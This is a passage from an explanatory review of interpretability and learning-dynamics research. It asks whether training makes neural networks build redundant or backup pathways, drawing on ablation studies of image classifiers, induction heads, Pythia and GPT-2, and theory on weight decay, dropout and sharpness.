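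The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, is another complication. Doimo and colleagues lowered it along a cosine curve over the whole run. If the curve ends at zero, the rate was down to about a tenth of its starting value at epoch 160 and about a fortieth at epoch 180. Smaller adjustments make the weights fluctuate less, which might be enough to improve subsets that were already nearly right. The low rate could also explain why the improvement stopped at epoch 180, since the weights were hardly changing by then. A run that held the rate fixed from epoch 160 would help to separate the effect of further training from the effect of the falling rate.

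### Networks that train and form no clones

Long training alone was not enough to produce clones. Doimo and colleagues had used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. When they trained the same network on the same images without it, no clones formed. The excess error of the subsets did not follow the 1/√n rule, and the reconstruction errors stayed about as correlated at the end of training as at the beginning. A network of a different design gave the same result. Morcos and colleagues even saw networks become less robust to ablation once they began to overfit.

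Clones did not form on ImageNet either, a much larger and harder collection of photographs. The widest network had 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the standard number, and after 120 epochs it still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Half of those neurons could not reconstruct the rest, and the errors did not become less correlated during training. Doimo and colleagues conclude that even this layer was too narrow to hold the relevant features of ImageNet more than once.

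That fits the idea that a network makes copies only when it has capacity left over from the task. But the comparison is confounded by weight decay. The ImageNet networks trained with less than a tenth of the weight decay used on CIFAR-10, where clones didn't form without it. The training objective seems to have mattered less, since clones formed under both objectives that Doimo and colleagues tried.

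Redundancy also depends on the network's width and its random starting weights. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter of normal to four times normal. They looked for prunable units, which can be removed with hardly any change to the output, and redundant units, whose activity is a linear combination of other units' activity.

One comparison used two sets of networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the same way, without weight decay or any similar technique, and varied only the spread of the starting weights. With a small spread, wider networks withstood random ablation much better than narrow ones, but their units were only slightly more correlated. With a large spread, the units in wider networks were far more correlated, but the networks gained much less robustness. Accuracy held up in both sets. So the starting weights, which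 are set before training, helped determine whether extra width led to robustness or to duplicated activity.

A construction by Casper and colleagues shows how duplicate neurons can fail to protect a network. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activity u, and the correct output is also u. If their outgoing weights are 10.5 and −9.5, their contributions add up to u. Removing the first neuron leaves −9.5u, and removing the second leaves 10.5u, so the output is correct only when both are present, even though their activities are identical. Conversely, removing a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the output, even if no other neuron resembles it.

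### Predictable attention

The same distinction affects how to read a striking result about language models. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Learning to Forget Attention*, trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch and measured what they call attention redundancy at four points. They took the contents of the stream just before an attention layer and fitted a linear formula to predict what the layer would output. If a is the actual output and â the prediction, their measure is

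R = 1 − ‖a − â‖ / ‖a‖,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.72 means that the prediction misses by 28% of the output's length.

| Training step | R | Prediction error on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 4.21 |
| 50,000 | 0.67 | 3.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.71 | 3.31 |
| 300,000 | 0.72 | 3.18 |

Shihab and colleagues interpret the rise as growing waste, because attention increasingly retrieves information that is already in the stream. But the rise isn't evidence of causal redundancy, because they obtained these numbers without removing anything from the network. To predict the output, the researchers fitted a formula outside the network. Later layers may have no equivalent of it, in which case they still depend on the attention layer to compute that output.

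A head that always produced the same output would be perfectly predictable, but the network might still fail without it. Qwen3-0.6B similarly relied on the nearly constant signal from Yavuz's twelve capital-city neurons.

The timing doesn't support a simple link between redundancy and the amount of training either. Almost all the rise in R came in the first 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, R rose by only 0.01, while the model's predictions kept improving.

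### A copying skill in Pythia

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, removed components from Pythia models at different points in training. Many early checkpoints of these models are public. The skill studied was copying a repeated sequence, where the model should predict "B" after "A" if "A B" has appeared earlier in the text.

The simplest circuit for this is a chain of two attention heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token that came before it, so the position of "B" carries the label "preceded by A". An induction head in a later layer attends to a position with that label and copies the token there.

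In the smallest model, just after the skill had formed, Dong found that only these two heads were individually necessary. A model with 160 million parameters also had two necessary heads. At that stage the skill depended on a chain that could be broken by removing a single head (a minimal joint cut of one).

By the last checkpoint of the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, ablating any single head left accuracy at 0.95, the same as in the intact model. Dong then looked for the smallest group of heads whose removal destroyed the skill. This group grew from one or two heads in the small or early models to three in the large or late ones. Dong interprets this as the skill having spread into interchangeable copies.

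This result is the closest in this section to what the hypothesis describes, but it comes from one preprint that measured the joint cut only for copying. The preprint also compares small, early models with large, late ones, so it mixes training time with size. A large model has more heads, and the skill might depend on several of them from the moment it forms. Dong also reports more generally that ablating single heads becomes uninformative at late checkpoints, and recommends dissecting a circuit soon after it forms. This suggests that training time is a factor, but the joint-cut figures don't show how much of the growth it accounts for. Separating the effects of time and size would require searching for the cut at successive checkpoints of a single model.

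The margin confound applies here too, because Dong compared early and late copying by accuracy, and a model that has trained for longer probably copies with a larger margin. In another experiment, Dong measured the margin instead of accuracy in six cases where accuracy had reached 100%.

The skill may also have changed. Dong found that newly formed copying circuits were narrow. Training on passages that repeat every 128 tokens did not help on a test with repeats every 64. If a model trained for longer copies over many distances, it may have acquired several heads with overlapping ranges. Some of these heads would seem redundant in any test where more than one of them can do the copying, although each might be necessary for some other kind of text.

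### Are new skills usually chains?

Dong also tested whether skills are generally brittle soon after they form, using three model sizes, five checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000, and seven skills, including counting and making a verb agree with its subject. In 32 cases, the model had the skill and at least two heads were individually necessary. Removing one necessary head left a median of 17% of the skill, while removing a random other head left all of it. If the necessary heads had contributed equally, removing one would have left between 50% and 83%, depending on how many there were.

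The result is less general than it sounds. A head counts as necessary only if the skill collapses without it, so selecting cases with at least two necessary heads largely guarantees that removing one will ruin the skill. The 32 cases also came from more than 100 combinations, and in the rest the model either lacked the skill or had fewer than two necessary heads. The experiment shows that some newly learned skills depend on chains, but not whether most do.

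Four inconclusive attempts by Dong suggest that some redundancy comes early in training. Dong tried to vary the strength of the previous-token head, which forms before the copying skill, and observe the effect. Dong attributes the inconclusive results to redundancy in that part of the circuit.

### Induction heads that add up

A much smaller model shows how several attention heads can come to share a skill while the model's size stays fixed. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP blocks. Each example contained two labeled images followed by one of them again without its label, which the model had to supply. The labels changed at random between examples, so the model could not memorize them and had to copy the right one from the example.

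At first the model guessed between the two labels. Then it improved abruptly, reaching 99.99% accuracy, as induction heads formed in the second layer. Head 3 became an induction head first and remained the strongest, but eventually all eight heads showed some induction behavior. Like the model that showed the Hydra effect, this one was trained without dropout. So in a single model of fixed size, more heads came to perform the task as training went on, at least judging by their attention patterns.

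At the end of training, ablating any head except head 3 had almost no effect. Ablating head 3 left accuracy at around 98%, and so did ablating the other seven and keeping head 3. By the reasoning of the previous section, head 3 and the other seven seem to back each other up. Removing either group lowers accuracy by about two points, whereas removing both would leave only the first layer, which could do little better than guess.

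Singh and colleagues instead call the heads additive. When they switched heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the model's error fell with each addition. The two descriptions are compatible, because the margin confound can make additive heads look like spares. Among the weaker heads, head 2 reached only 75% accuracy alone and head 5 about 65%, so the group that replaces head 3 does so by combining partial answers.

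The heads' mistakes were correlated, probably because some examples were harder for every head. On the examples that head 3 got wrong when working alone, head 5 got only 56% right, compared with 65% overall. This correlation makes the group less reliable than eight independent copies would be.

The first layer also had spare heads. Three of its heads acted as previous-token heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. One previous-token head fed three induction heads, and some induction heads drew on more than one previous-token head. This resembles the arrangement in which every stage has its own spare.

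Singh and colleagues also found evidence against a simple link between training and redundancy. They trained the model again with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Whichever head they chose, the model learned the task almost perfectly, though later than with all eight. A network can therefore learn this behavior well without redundancy among its induction heads, and the extra heads appear to speed up learning.

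Training also made the direct connection from first-layer heads to the output less important. Early on, these heads improved the predictions by writing directly to the output. By the end, cutting that connection lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and the heads' remaining function was to provide input to the second layer.

Singh and colleagues ablated single heads only in the fully trained network, so they didn't measure whether the smallest set of heads that must be removed together to break the behavior grew as the number of induction heads increased.

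### Noise in the weights

Besides ablating heads, Dong added random noise to all the weights and found the level at which a skill broke down. In Pythia, the previous-token head tolerated between 5.3 and 6.4 times as much noise as the induction head that depends on it. Across two families of models, the component tolerated more noise than the circuit built on it in 20 of 21 comparisons. At an intermediate noise level, copying failed while the previous-token head still worked.

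Dong explains this as a weakest-link effect, in which a chain can withstand no more noise than its most fragile part. The chain also depends on the connection between its parts, and the experiments suggest that this connection fails at much lower noise levels than the previous-token head does.

The previous-token head forms before the copying skill, but the gap is too small for the extra training to explain a fivefold difference in robustness. In Dong's measurements, the skill forms at about 1.24 times the training step at which the head does. If the head forms at step 1,000, the skill forms at about step 1,240, and by the end of a 143,000-step run both have had almost the same amount of further training. The structure of the circuit is a plausible alternative explanation.

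The noise level that destroyed copying was also about the same in models from 31 million to 410 million parameters. If larger models hold more copies of the circuit, the extra copies don't seem to have helped much against noise. This may be because noise in every weight damages all the copies at once. The effect of noise on a whole network, rather than on one circuit, is a separate question that comes up again with very long training.

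### A distinction without a backup

Fully trained language models do not always have a spare circuit for a familiar distinction. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that handles animacy, the difference between living agents and things. For example, a person such as an engineer should follow "The bridge was inspected by the", while something like a storm should follow "The bridge was flooded by the". In GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, they ranked the connections between components by how much each influenced this choice.

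Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than a tenth of the effect in every model, and removing other groups of 20 did no comparable damage. Punzo and colleagues then removed the whole circuit they had found and searched again in what remained, and they repeated this after removing only the circuit's core. Neither search found a strong backup, although this method could have detected even one that is inactive while the main circuit is intact.

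Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on what "well-learned" means. English text is full of sentences that distinguish people from things, so the models must have seen an enormous number of examples in training. Yet they preferred people after one sentence and things after its partner in only 45% to 50% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. Punzo and colleagues searched for circuits only in the pairs that the models got right, but the models had still not mastered the behavior. Animacy is therefore a counterexample if "well-learned" means seen often in training, but if it means performed accurately, animacy could be the kind of marginal behavior that, under the hypothesis, should run on a single chain.

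The missing backup may also have a more mundane explanation. One of the most influential connections in these circuits ran from the input to the first layer's MLP block, where information about the verb starts to spread through the model. If most routes begin there, cutting that connection would disable them, however many there are in later layers.

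## Why would training build parallel pathways, and when would it not?

Long training was not enough to produce spare copies, since some networks formed them and others did not. Gradient descent does not directly reward spares either. It adjusts every weight to reduce the network's error, and it normally computes that error with every component in place, so a backup that is never used does not lower it. If copies form, something else must produce them as a by-product. Several things could do this, and some of them work against each other.

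### Shared gradients and head starts

Suppose a network's output is the sum of several pathways' contributions, and the output is too low. Raising any contribution would help, so every pathway receives a gradient, and several can learn the same thing at once. If each pathway is a single weight, they all receive the same gradient and grow by the same amount until the sum is right.

A longer pathway's contribution is the product of several weights, and the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the others, so a pathway with small weights learns slowly. Suppose one pathway's weights start at 0.2, another's start at 0.1, and the target output is 1. With one weight per pathway, each gains 0.35, and the pathways end up contributing 0.55 and 0.45. With two weights per pathway, all the weights grow at the same percentage rate, so they stay in a ratio of two to one and the first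 pathway supplies 80% of the output. With three, the first pathway's weights grow at a faster percentage rate, and it supplies 99.5%.

These figures assume very small training steps and pathways that share no weights. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) recounts that Shi and colleagues showed in 2022, under similar assumptions, that parallel pathways end in a "winner-takes-all" solution. A temporary early deficit in one pathway had a similar effect in the two-pathway networks of *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023). The other pathway learned more of the feature, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

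### How early success starves later copies

Once one pathway gets the answer right, the gradient shrinks for every pathway. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, under which each example's gradient is proportional to the probability the network still gives to wrong answers. With two classes, that probability is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. A component that starts learning when the margin is already 5 receives about one seventy-fifth of the signal the first component received at the start.

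*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features of the data slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. For a two-class problem and a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly in its weights, they proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled in a certain way.

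Their simplest demonstration used points in a plane and a network with 500 hidden units. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap that let a line separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not change this. A penalty on large outputs did, because it kept the horizontal coordinate from satisfying the training objective so completely.

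Pezeshki and colleagues studied different features in the data, whereas a spare pathway may use the same feature as the original. Applying their result to spare pathways is therefore an inference, but the gradient fades in the same way in both cases. This fading counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, because new pathways for a behavior should be harder to form once the network has mastered it. Pathways that develop together from the start can avoid this gradient starvation.

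Examples that a network still gets wrong continue to supply a gradient, so components that form later in training could learn to correct earlier ones. Singh and colleagues suggested this for two induction heads that appeared after head 3, the strongest in their small transformer. The heads' mistakes are correlated, which counts against this conjecture, because a head that had specialized in head 3's mistakes should do better on those examples than on others.

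### Large training steps spread the work

Kim and Lee found that the winner-takes-all result can reverse when the training steps are large. The reason involves sharpness, or how steeply the error curves upward around a solution. If the error is ½sx², where x is the distance from the solution and s is the sharpness, one step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηs)x. When ηs exceeds 2, every step overshoots the solution and ends farther from it than before. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle on a solution whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

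Kim and Lee proved that when pathways are longer than two weights, spreading the output evenly across them gives the least sharp solution in the family they studied. With three weights per pathway and an output of 1, the sharpness is 3 for a single pathway and about 2.38 for two equal ones. A learning rate of 0.75 limits sharpness to about 2.67, which rules out the single pathway but not the even split.

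In the simulated networks, one pathway dominated at first, because the sharpness is low while all the contributions are small. As that pathway's contribution grew, the sharpness passed the limit and the output began to oscillate around its target. The oscillations shifted some of the contribution to the weaker pathway until the sharpness fell back to the limit. The same thing happened in a small nonlinear network with two pathways. Steps that are too large can push the leading pathway's contribution past zero, which stops the rebalancing.

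The step size causes this shift from a single chain to parallel pathways, even though the sequence resembles the one in the hypothesis. With small steps, the single pathway stays dominant once the network has learned the task, and further practice does not create a second one.

### What weight decay costs

Weight decay acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A toy calculation gives the price of a copy. Let n equal pathways each be a product of L equal weights of size a, and let their contributions sum to an output w. Then

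n·aᴸ = w, so a = (w/n)^(1/L).

There are n·L weights, so the sum of their squares is

n·L·a² = L · w^(2/L) · n^(1 − 2/L).

The number of copies enters only through the last factor, and its exponent changes sign at L = 2. For an output of 1:

| Weights per pathway | Cost of one copy | Cost of four copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.76 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

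Weight decay therefore favors copies of a single weight, is indifferent to copies of a two-weight pathway and penalizes copies of anything longer.

Each of the four copies in the table supplies only a quarter of the output, so they can back each other up only if a quarter is enough to sustain the behavior. If each pathway had to produce the full output alone, four pathways would incur four times the weight-decay penalty of one, at any depth. Weight decay therefore discourages full backups, even where dividing the output among pathways adds no penalty.

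Published results on representation cost, the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can produce a given function, have the same dependence on depth as the toy model. The closest match is reported in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023). For L-layer linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, where every pathway is separate, the penalty is an ℓ^q norm with q = 2/L, which amounts to raising each contribution to the power 2/L and adding them up, as the toy model does. For fully connected linear networks, *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) applies the same power to the singular values, which measure how strongly the network stretches its input in each separate direction. For two-layer networks with ordinary neurons, *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) concludes that weight decay favors solutions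 with few active connections. The last two results concern how many different directions or neurons a network uses, so they support the formula but don't show that real networks avoid duplicates.

Kim and Lee's model has no weight decay, which would oppose the pressure toward low sharpness. For pathways of equal length L, spreading the output over n of them multiplies the weight-decay penalty by n^(1 − 2/L) and the sharpness by the inverse of that factor, n^(2/L − 1). With four pathways of three weights each, the penalty rises by 59% and the sharpness falls by 37%. Which effect is stronger would depend on the learning rate and the strength of the decay.

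Most pathways in a real network also share part of their route. A spare neuron that takes input from the same earlier units as the original adds only one step in and one step out, which is the L = 2 case, so weight decay doesn't penalize it. Weight decay does penalize duplicating a whole chain from input to output. The toy model therefore allows clones in the last hidden layer, but it doesn't explain why Doimo and colleagues found clones only in networks trained with weight decay. Weight decay may remove the accidental differences between neurons that would otherwise keep them from becoming copies.

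### Dropout pays for spares up to a point

Dropout rewards spares directly, because it makes the network produce its answers during training with a random fraction of its units missing. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, worked out the effect for linear networks with one hidden layer. On average, dropout adds a penalty proportional to

Σ ‖uᵢ‖² ‖vᵢ‖²,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights on the two sides of hidden unit i. If n units each supply w/n of a single output, the sum is n·(w/n)², or w²/n. Four units therefore incur a quarter of the penalty that one would, although weight decay is indifferent between the two arrangements. Mianjy and colleagues showed that dropout tends to equalize the units' weights. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found in nonlinear networks that the incoming weights of hidden neurons gather around a few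 directions, which means that many neurons come to respond to much the same thing.

Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network that has memorized its training examples could withstand dropout by copying information from one unit to others, but that dropout would encourage only as many copies as the network needed at the dropout rate used in training. To test this, they trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some with the true labels and others with random labels, and then ablated increasing fractions of the units.

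All the networks lost little training accuracy until the ablated fraction reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, networks trained on random labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on true labels. The true-label networks were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, so their extra robustness probably came from something other than dropout. Overcapacity alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same number of units, though fitting random labels may have used more of them.

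Backups also arise without dropout. One example is the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate when an earlier one is ablated. Other training techniques may contribute. Morcos and colleagues found that image classifiers tolerated ablation consistently better when trained with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity using its values across a batch of examples.

### Several clues to one fact

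The training data may also lead a network to build backups. A text usually contains several clues to the same underlying fact, such as its subject, and a network that reads them in different places can rely on the others if it loses one. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, tested whether such structure produces the Hydra effect.

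Each generated sequence had 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments. In the hierarchical version, each sequence had a hidden variable with four possible values, which influenced a second hidden variable in each segment. Six tokens in each segment gave evidence about that segment's variable, and a final token depended on both variables. To predict the final token well, a model had to combine evidence from different segments. In the flat version, the final token depended only on its own segment's variable, so other segments did not help predict it.

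Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of small transformers, each with six layers of eight heads. One model in each pair was trained on hierarchical data and the other was not, but both had the same random seed and trained for 5,000 steps. The researchers then set single heads to zero and measured how much more the later layers favored the correct token. This compensation was clearly present in the models trained on hierarchical data and close to zero in the others. At the end of training, the average difference within a pair was 1.82 times the standard deviation of those differences, which is a large effect. Ablating whole layers gave a weaker result that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

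They also trained two 17-million-parameter language models, one on text from an artificial grammar with nested structure and the other on text in which each token depended only on the few before it. The grammar model compensated for ablated layers even more than OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language, while the other model did not. This comparison used only layer ablations.

In the small models, the same amount of training produced very different amounts of compensation, which is evidence that the amount of training isn't the only cause. This doesn't establish that hierarchy in the data creates spare pathways. A model trained on flat data has no use for information from other segments, so its later layers may have had little useful work to replace. The measure also counts any rise in a later layer's support for the right token, even one that comes only from weaker erasure.

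Rohweder and colleagues also offer a proof that hierarchical data leads to the Hydra effect, but its assumptions do much of the work:

- The text contains separate sets of clues to the same hidden variable, and these are independent once that variable is known.
- Training on one set of clues barely interferes with training on another.
- Additional evidence has diminishing returns, so each further contribution raises the right answer's score by less.
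- Given the hidden variable and everything else in the network, the ablated unit's average contribution is approximately zero. This step appears in the proof but not among the numbered assumptions.

The last assumption is hard to accept. A unit that provides useful evidence should push toward the right answer on average, even when other units do too. Assuming that this push is zero rules out the main harm an ablation could do, and the theorem's conclusion is that ablation does not lower the right answer's score on average. The check on interference is also weak, because the assumption requires low interference between every pair of units, but the experiment tracked only the pair of heads with the lowest value. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

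### When extra heads do harm

In a model simple enough to solve mathematically, redundant heads make predictions worse. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a single attention layer that receives a sequence of noisy tokens, only one of which also carries a signal. The layer has to pick out that token, and its output is the plain average of what its heads retrieve.

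Training first moved all the heads in the same direction, toward the average signal. They separated only later, as they learned to recognize different variations of the signal, starting with the strongest. In this case redundancy fell as training went on, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

The extra heads do harm because standard attention gives every head a fixed total amount of attention to distribute. A head that doesn't detect the current signal still has to attend to something, so it adds noise to the average. If one head detects a signal and another detects its opposite, only one of them is useful on any given sequence. The other retrieves mostly irrelevant tokens and still contributes half the output. Sagitova and colleagues proved that when the signal can take opposite forms, standard attention always leaves some error, however strong the signal is. With a variant that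 lets a head contribute nothing, the error can go to zero as the signal grows.

The harm comes from heads that don't suit the current input, so exact copies of a useful head need not be harmful. When all the heads could align with the signal at once, standard attention did about as well as the variant. Real transformers can also filter out some of the noise in other ways, and Sagitova and colleagues note that redundant components are eventually harmless in a different solvable model. Their result shows that spare heads can do harm, and that a network may need a way to suppress them until they are useful.

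### Could learning favor programs that correct their own errors?

A more speculative argument comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same behavior. As data arrive, a Bayesian learner comes to assign more probability to solutions surrounded by a larger volume of settings that work almost as well, when the solutions are equally accurate. The volume of settings with an error below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient, so a lower λ means a larger volume.

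The essay *Simple versus Short* applies this to computer programs run on a machine that misreads a certain symbol in the code with probability p. If one misreading can make the answer wrong, the chance of a wrong answer grows in proportion to p, and the error measure grows as p². If the program recovers from any single misreading, it takes two to make the answer wrong, and the error measure grows as p⁴ or a higher power. Ignoring constants, keeping the error measure below 0.0001 requires p below 0.01 in the first case but only below 0.1 in the second. The symbol's contribution to λ falls from 1/2 to at most 1/4, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the self-correcting program to an equally accurate one of the same length. One way to correct errors is to run the program several times and take a majority vote, much as von Neumann proposed for unreliable machines.

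*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) develops the argument rigorously for noisy Turing machines, idealized computers whose code is subject to such misreadings. It works through a small program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. There are 30 ways to misread one of the program's symbols, and for 24 of them a single misreading never changes the answer on strings of one or two letters. When only those 24 can occur, λ is at most 6, whereas it would be 12 if each contributed its full 1/2.

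*Simple versus Short* says nobody knows whether neural network training shares this preference, though it names backup heads as a good candidate for an example. The argument about Turing machines has not yet been extended to neural networks, which are trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning, and don't normally misread their own weights while they run. Dropout adds similar noise, but backups also form without it.

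In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that when two heads in a layer always attend to the same places, many of their weights can change together without affecting the output. For heads of size 64, this gives 8,192 free directions, which lowers the effective number of parameters. They caution that the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only at the lowest possible error, which real networks usually don't reach. An idle head also leaves many of its weights free to vary, so this count alone is no reason to expect training to produce a spare copy rather than an idle head.

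## Do memorized answers depend on fewer components than general rules?

If "well-learned" means learning a general rule instead of memorizing examples, the hypothesis predicts that memorized answers should be easier to destroy by ablation. The networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on shuffled labels seem to support this, because they lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on the true labels.

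### Ablating networks that have memorized

Morcos and colleagues ran this test on three image classifiers, one each for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They set units to zero in random order, one after another, and recorded the remaining training accuracy. The resulting cumulative ablation curve starts near 100% and ends at chance. They used the area under the curve to measure robustness, since it is larger when accuracy stays high as more units are removed.

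Shuffling more of the labels did not always make accuracy fall sooner. Adding random noise to every unit also hurt the shuffled-label networks more in the digit and CIFAR-10 experiments, so the difference doesn't depend on switching off whole units.

This fits the hypothesis, but Morcos and colleagues expected it for a different reason. They argued that memorizing uses more of the network. One set of units can apply a rule to thousands of images, but each memorized image needs some capacity of its own, so a random ablation is more likely to hit something that a memorizing network is using. On this account, the generalizing network may survive because more of its units are idle, not because it has backups for the units it uses. The curves also measure only whether answers are right, and if networks fit shuffled labels with smaller margins, milder damage would be enough to change their answers.

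### Robustness as a predictor of generalization

Shuffled labels are artificial, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate. The five that generalized best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, robustness seemed to jump between two levels, perhaps because training tended to find only a few kinds of solution.

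In another experiment, they trained two networks with each of 96 combinations of training settings. The rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and accuracy on new images was 0.914 (1 would mean identical rankings). When they picked the most robust of 48 randomly chosen combinations, it was among the five most accurate 83% of the time, and its accuracy was on average only one percentage point below the best.

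Robustness to random ablation therefore predicted generalization well in these networks, but the correlation doesn't show that spare pathways cause generalization. The settings included the learning rate, which could affect both. In Kim and Lee's model, large training steps distributed the computation across several pathways without any change in the task.

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, found a weaker relationship. Among 96 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the correlation between robustness to random ablation and generalization error was −0.61. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Morcos and colleagues correlated rankings and Collins and colleagues correlated the values themselves.

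Morcos and colleagues tracked a network as it learned to classify handwritten digits. The area under the curve began to shrink just as the errors on training and test images started to diverge, which is the usual sign of overfitting. From then on, further training on the same examples made the network easier to damage.

In Doimo and colleagues' network, by contrast, subsets of neurons kept improving after the full network stopped making training errors, but the full network was also still getting better at classifying new images. The two findings are compatible if robustness tracks generalization more closely than it tracks training time.

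### Important directions

Collins and colleagues also raised an objection to reading these curves as evidence of redundancy. A layer's activity can be described in terms of individual units or directions, which are patterns of activity across many units. The researchers used two standard methods to find the few directions that best reproduce a layer's activity on a batch of images.

When they kept only those directions, networks trained on correct labels did better than networks that had memorized. When they removed those directions instead, the networks trained on correct labels did worse. Networks that generalize are thus robust to losing random units but vulnerable to losing their most important directions.

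A toy example shows how both can be true. Suppose a layer has 100 units. In one network, they all carry the same signal, such as evidence that the picture shows a frog. In another, each unit responds to a single memorized image.

| Network | Remove half the units at random | Remove the most important direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units share one signal | Half the signal remains, which may be enough for every image | The signal disappears for every image |
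| Each unit serves one memorized image | Half the images are lost | About one image's worth of information is lost |

The first network relies mostly on one direction, so removing that direction destroys the behavior, even though many of its units can stand in for one another. The network is therefore redundant if we count units but not if we count directions, and the size of the minimal joint cut depends on which we treat as components. The ablation curves of Morcos and colleagues show at most that many units carry the information a generalizing network needs, not that the network has a second signal to use if the first disappears.

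The objection has its own weakness, because some of the extra damage to the generalizing network may simply reflect how much activity Collins and colleagues removed. If that network's activity lies mostly in ten directions, removing them takes away nearly all of it. Removing ten directions from a memorizing network, whose activity lies in many more, leaves much of the activity in place.

### Counting the units behind one answer

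An ablation curve shows how a whole network deteriorates. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues compared memorized and general answers more directly by estimating how many units each answer depended on. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images mislabeled. They took 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 correctly labeled images and, for each, removed one unit at a time until the network changed its answer. In most layers, a unit was a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter to different parts of the image. At each step they chose the unit that mattered most to that image, while trying to preserve the answers to other images.

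Changing the network's prediction on a mislabeled example required removing 5.1 units on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labeled one. More than 90% of the mislabeled examples required removing fewer than ten. The units for both kinds of example were spread over similar layers, but removing those for a mislabeled example did less harm to predictions on the rest of the training set.

This difference arose even though the training method was not designed to make the network store memorized labels in few units. It is close to a direct comparison of minimal joint cuts, and it goes in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The search removed the unit that looked best at each step, so the figures are upper bounds on the smallest cut. Still, an average of five removals suggests that most memorized labels did not depend on a chain that removing any one of these units would break.

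However, differences in margin could confound this comparison. If a network has memorized "truck" as the label for a picture of a frog, the general features it has learned about frogs still favor "frog". The margin of "truck" over "frog" may therefore be small, and removing a few units could be enough to change the answer. When a frog is correctly labeled, the general features support the label.

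In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues found evidence of such rivals by editing the weights of an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels wrong. The share of mislabeled images that got their memorized label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, while the share that got the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. The network could evidently produce many of the true labels once the edit suppressed the memorized ones. Maini and colleagues' threefold difference might therefore shrink in a comparison of examples with equal margins.

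Memorized labels looked redundant at the level of whole layers. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, the network went back to giving nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels. This doesn't mean that the network could work without the reset layer, which had to relearn how to pass on the signals it received.

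### Confining memories by design

Maini and colleagues then changed the training method so that the network would store memories in known units. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some units active for every image and assigns each image a small subset of the remaining units, which are active in training only when that image comes up.

After training on CIFAR-10, the network gave 99.3% of the mislabeled images their assigned labels. Switching off all the image-specific units reduced this to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Many of the correctly labeled images that the network then got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, so it may have had to memorize them.

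These figures show that a training method can confine memories to chosen units, but not where an ordinary network stores them. With standard dropout, the network also memorized 99.5% of the wrong labels, but not in a known set of units.

### Memories that depend on the rule

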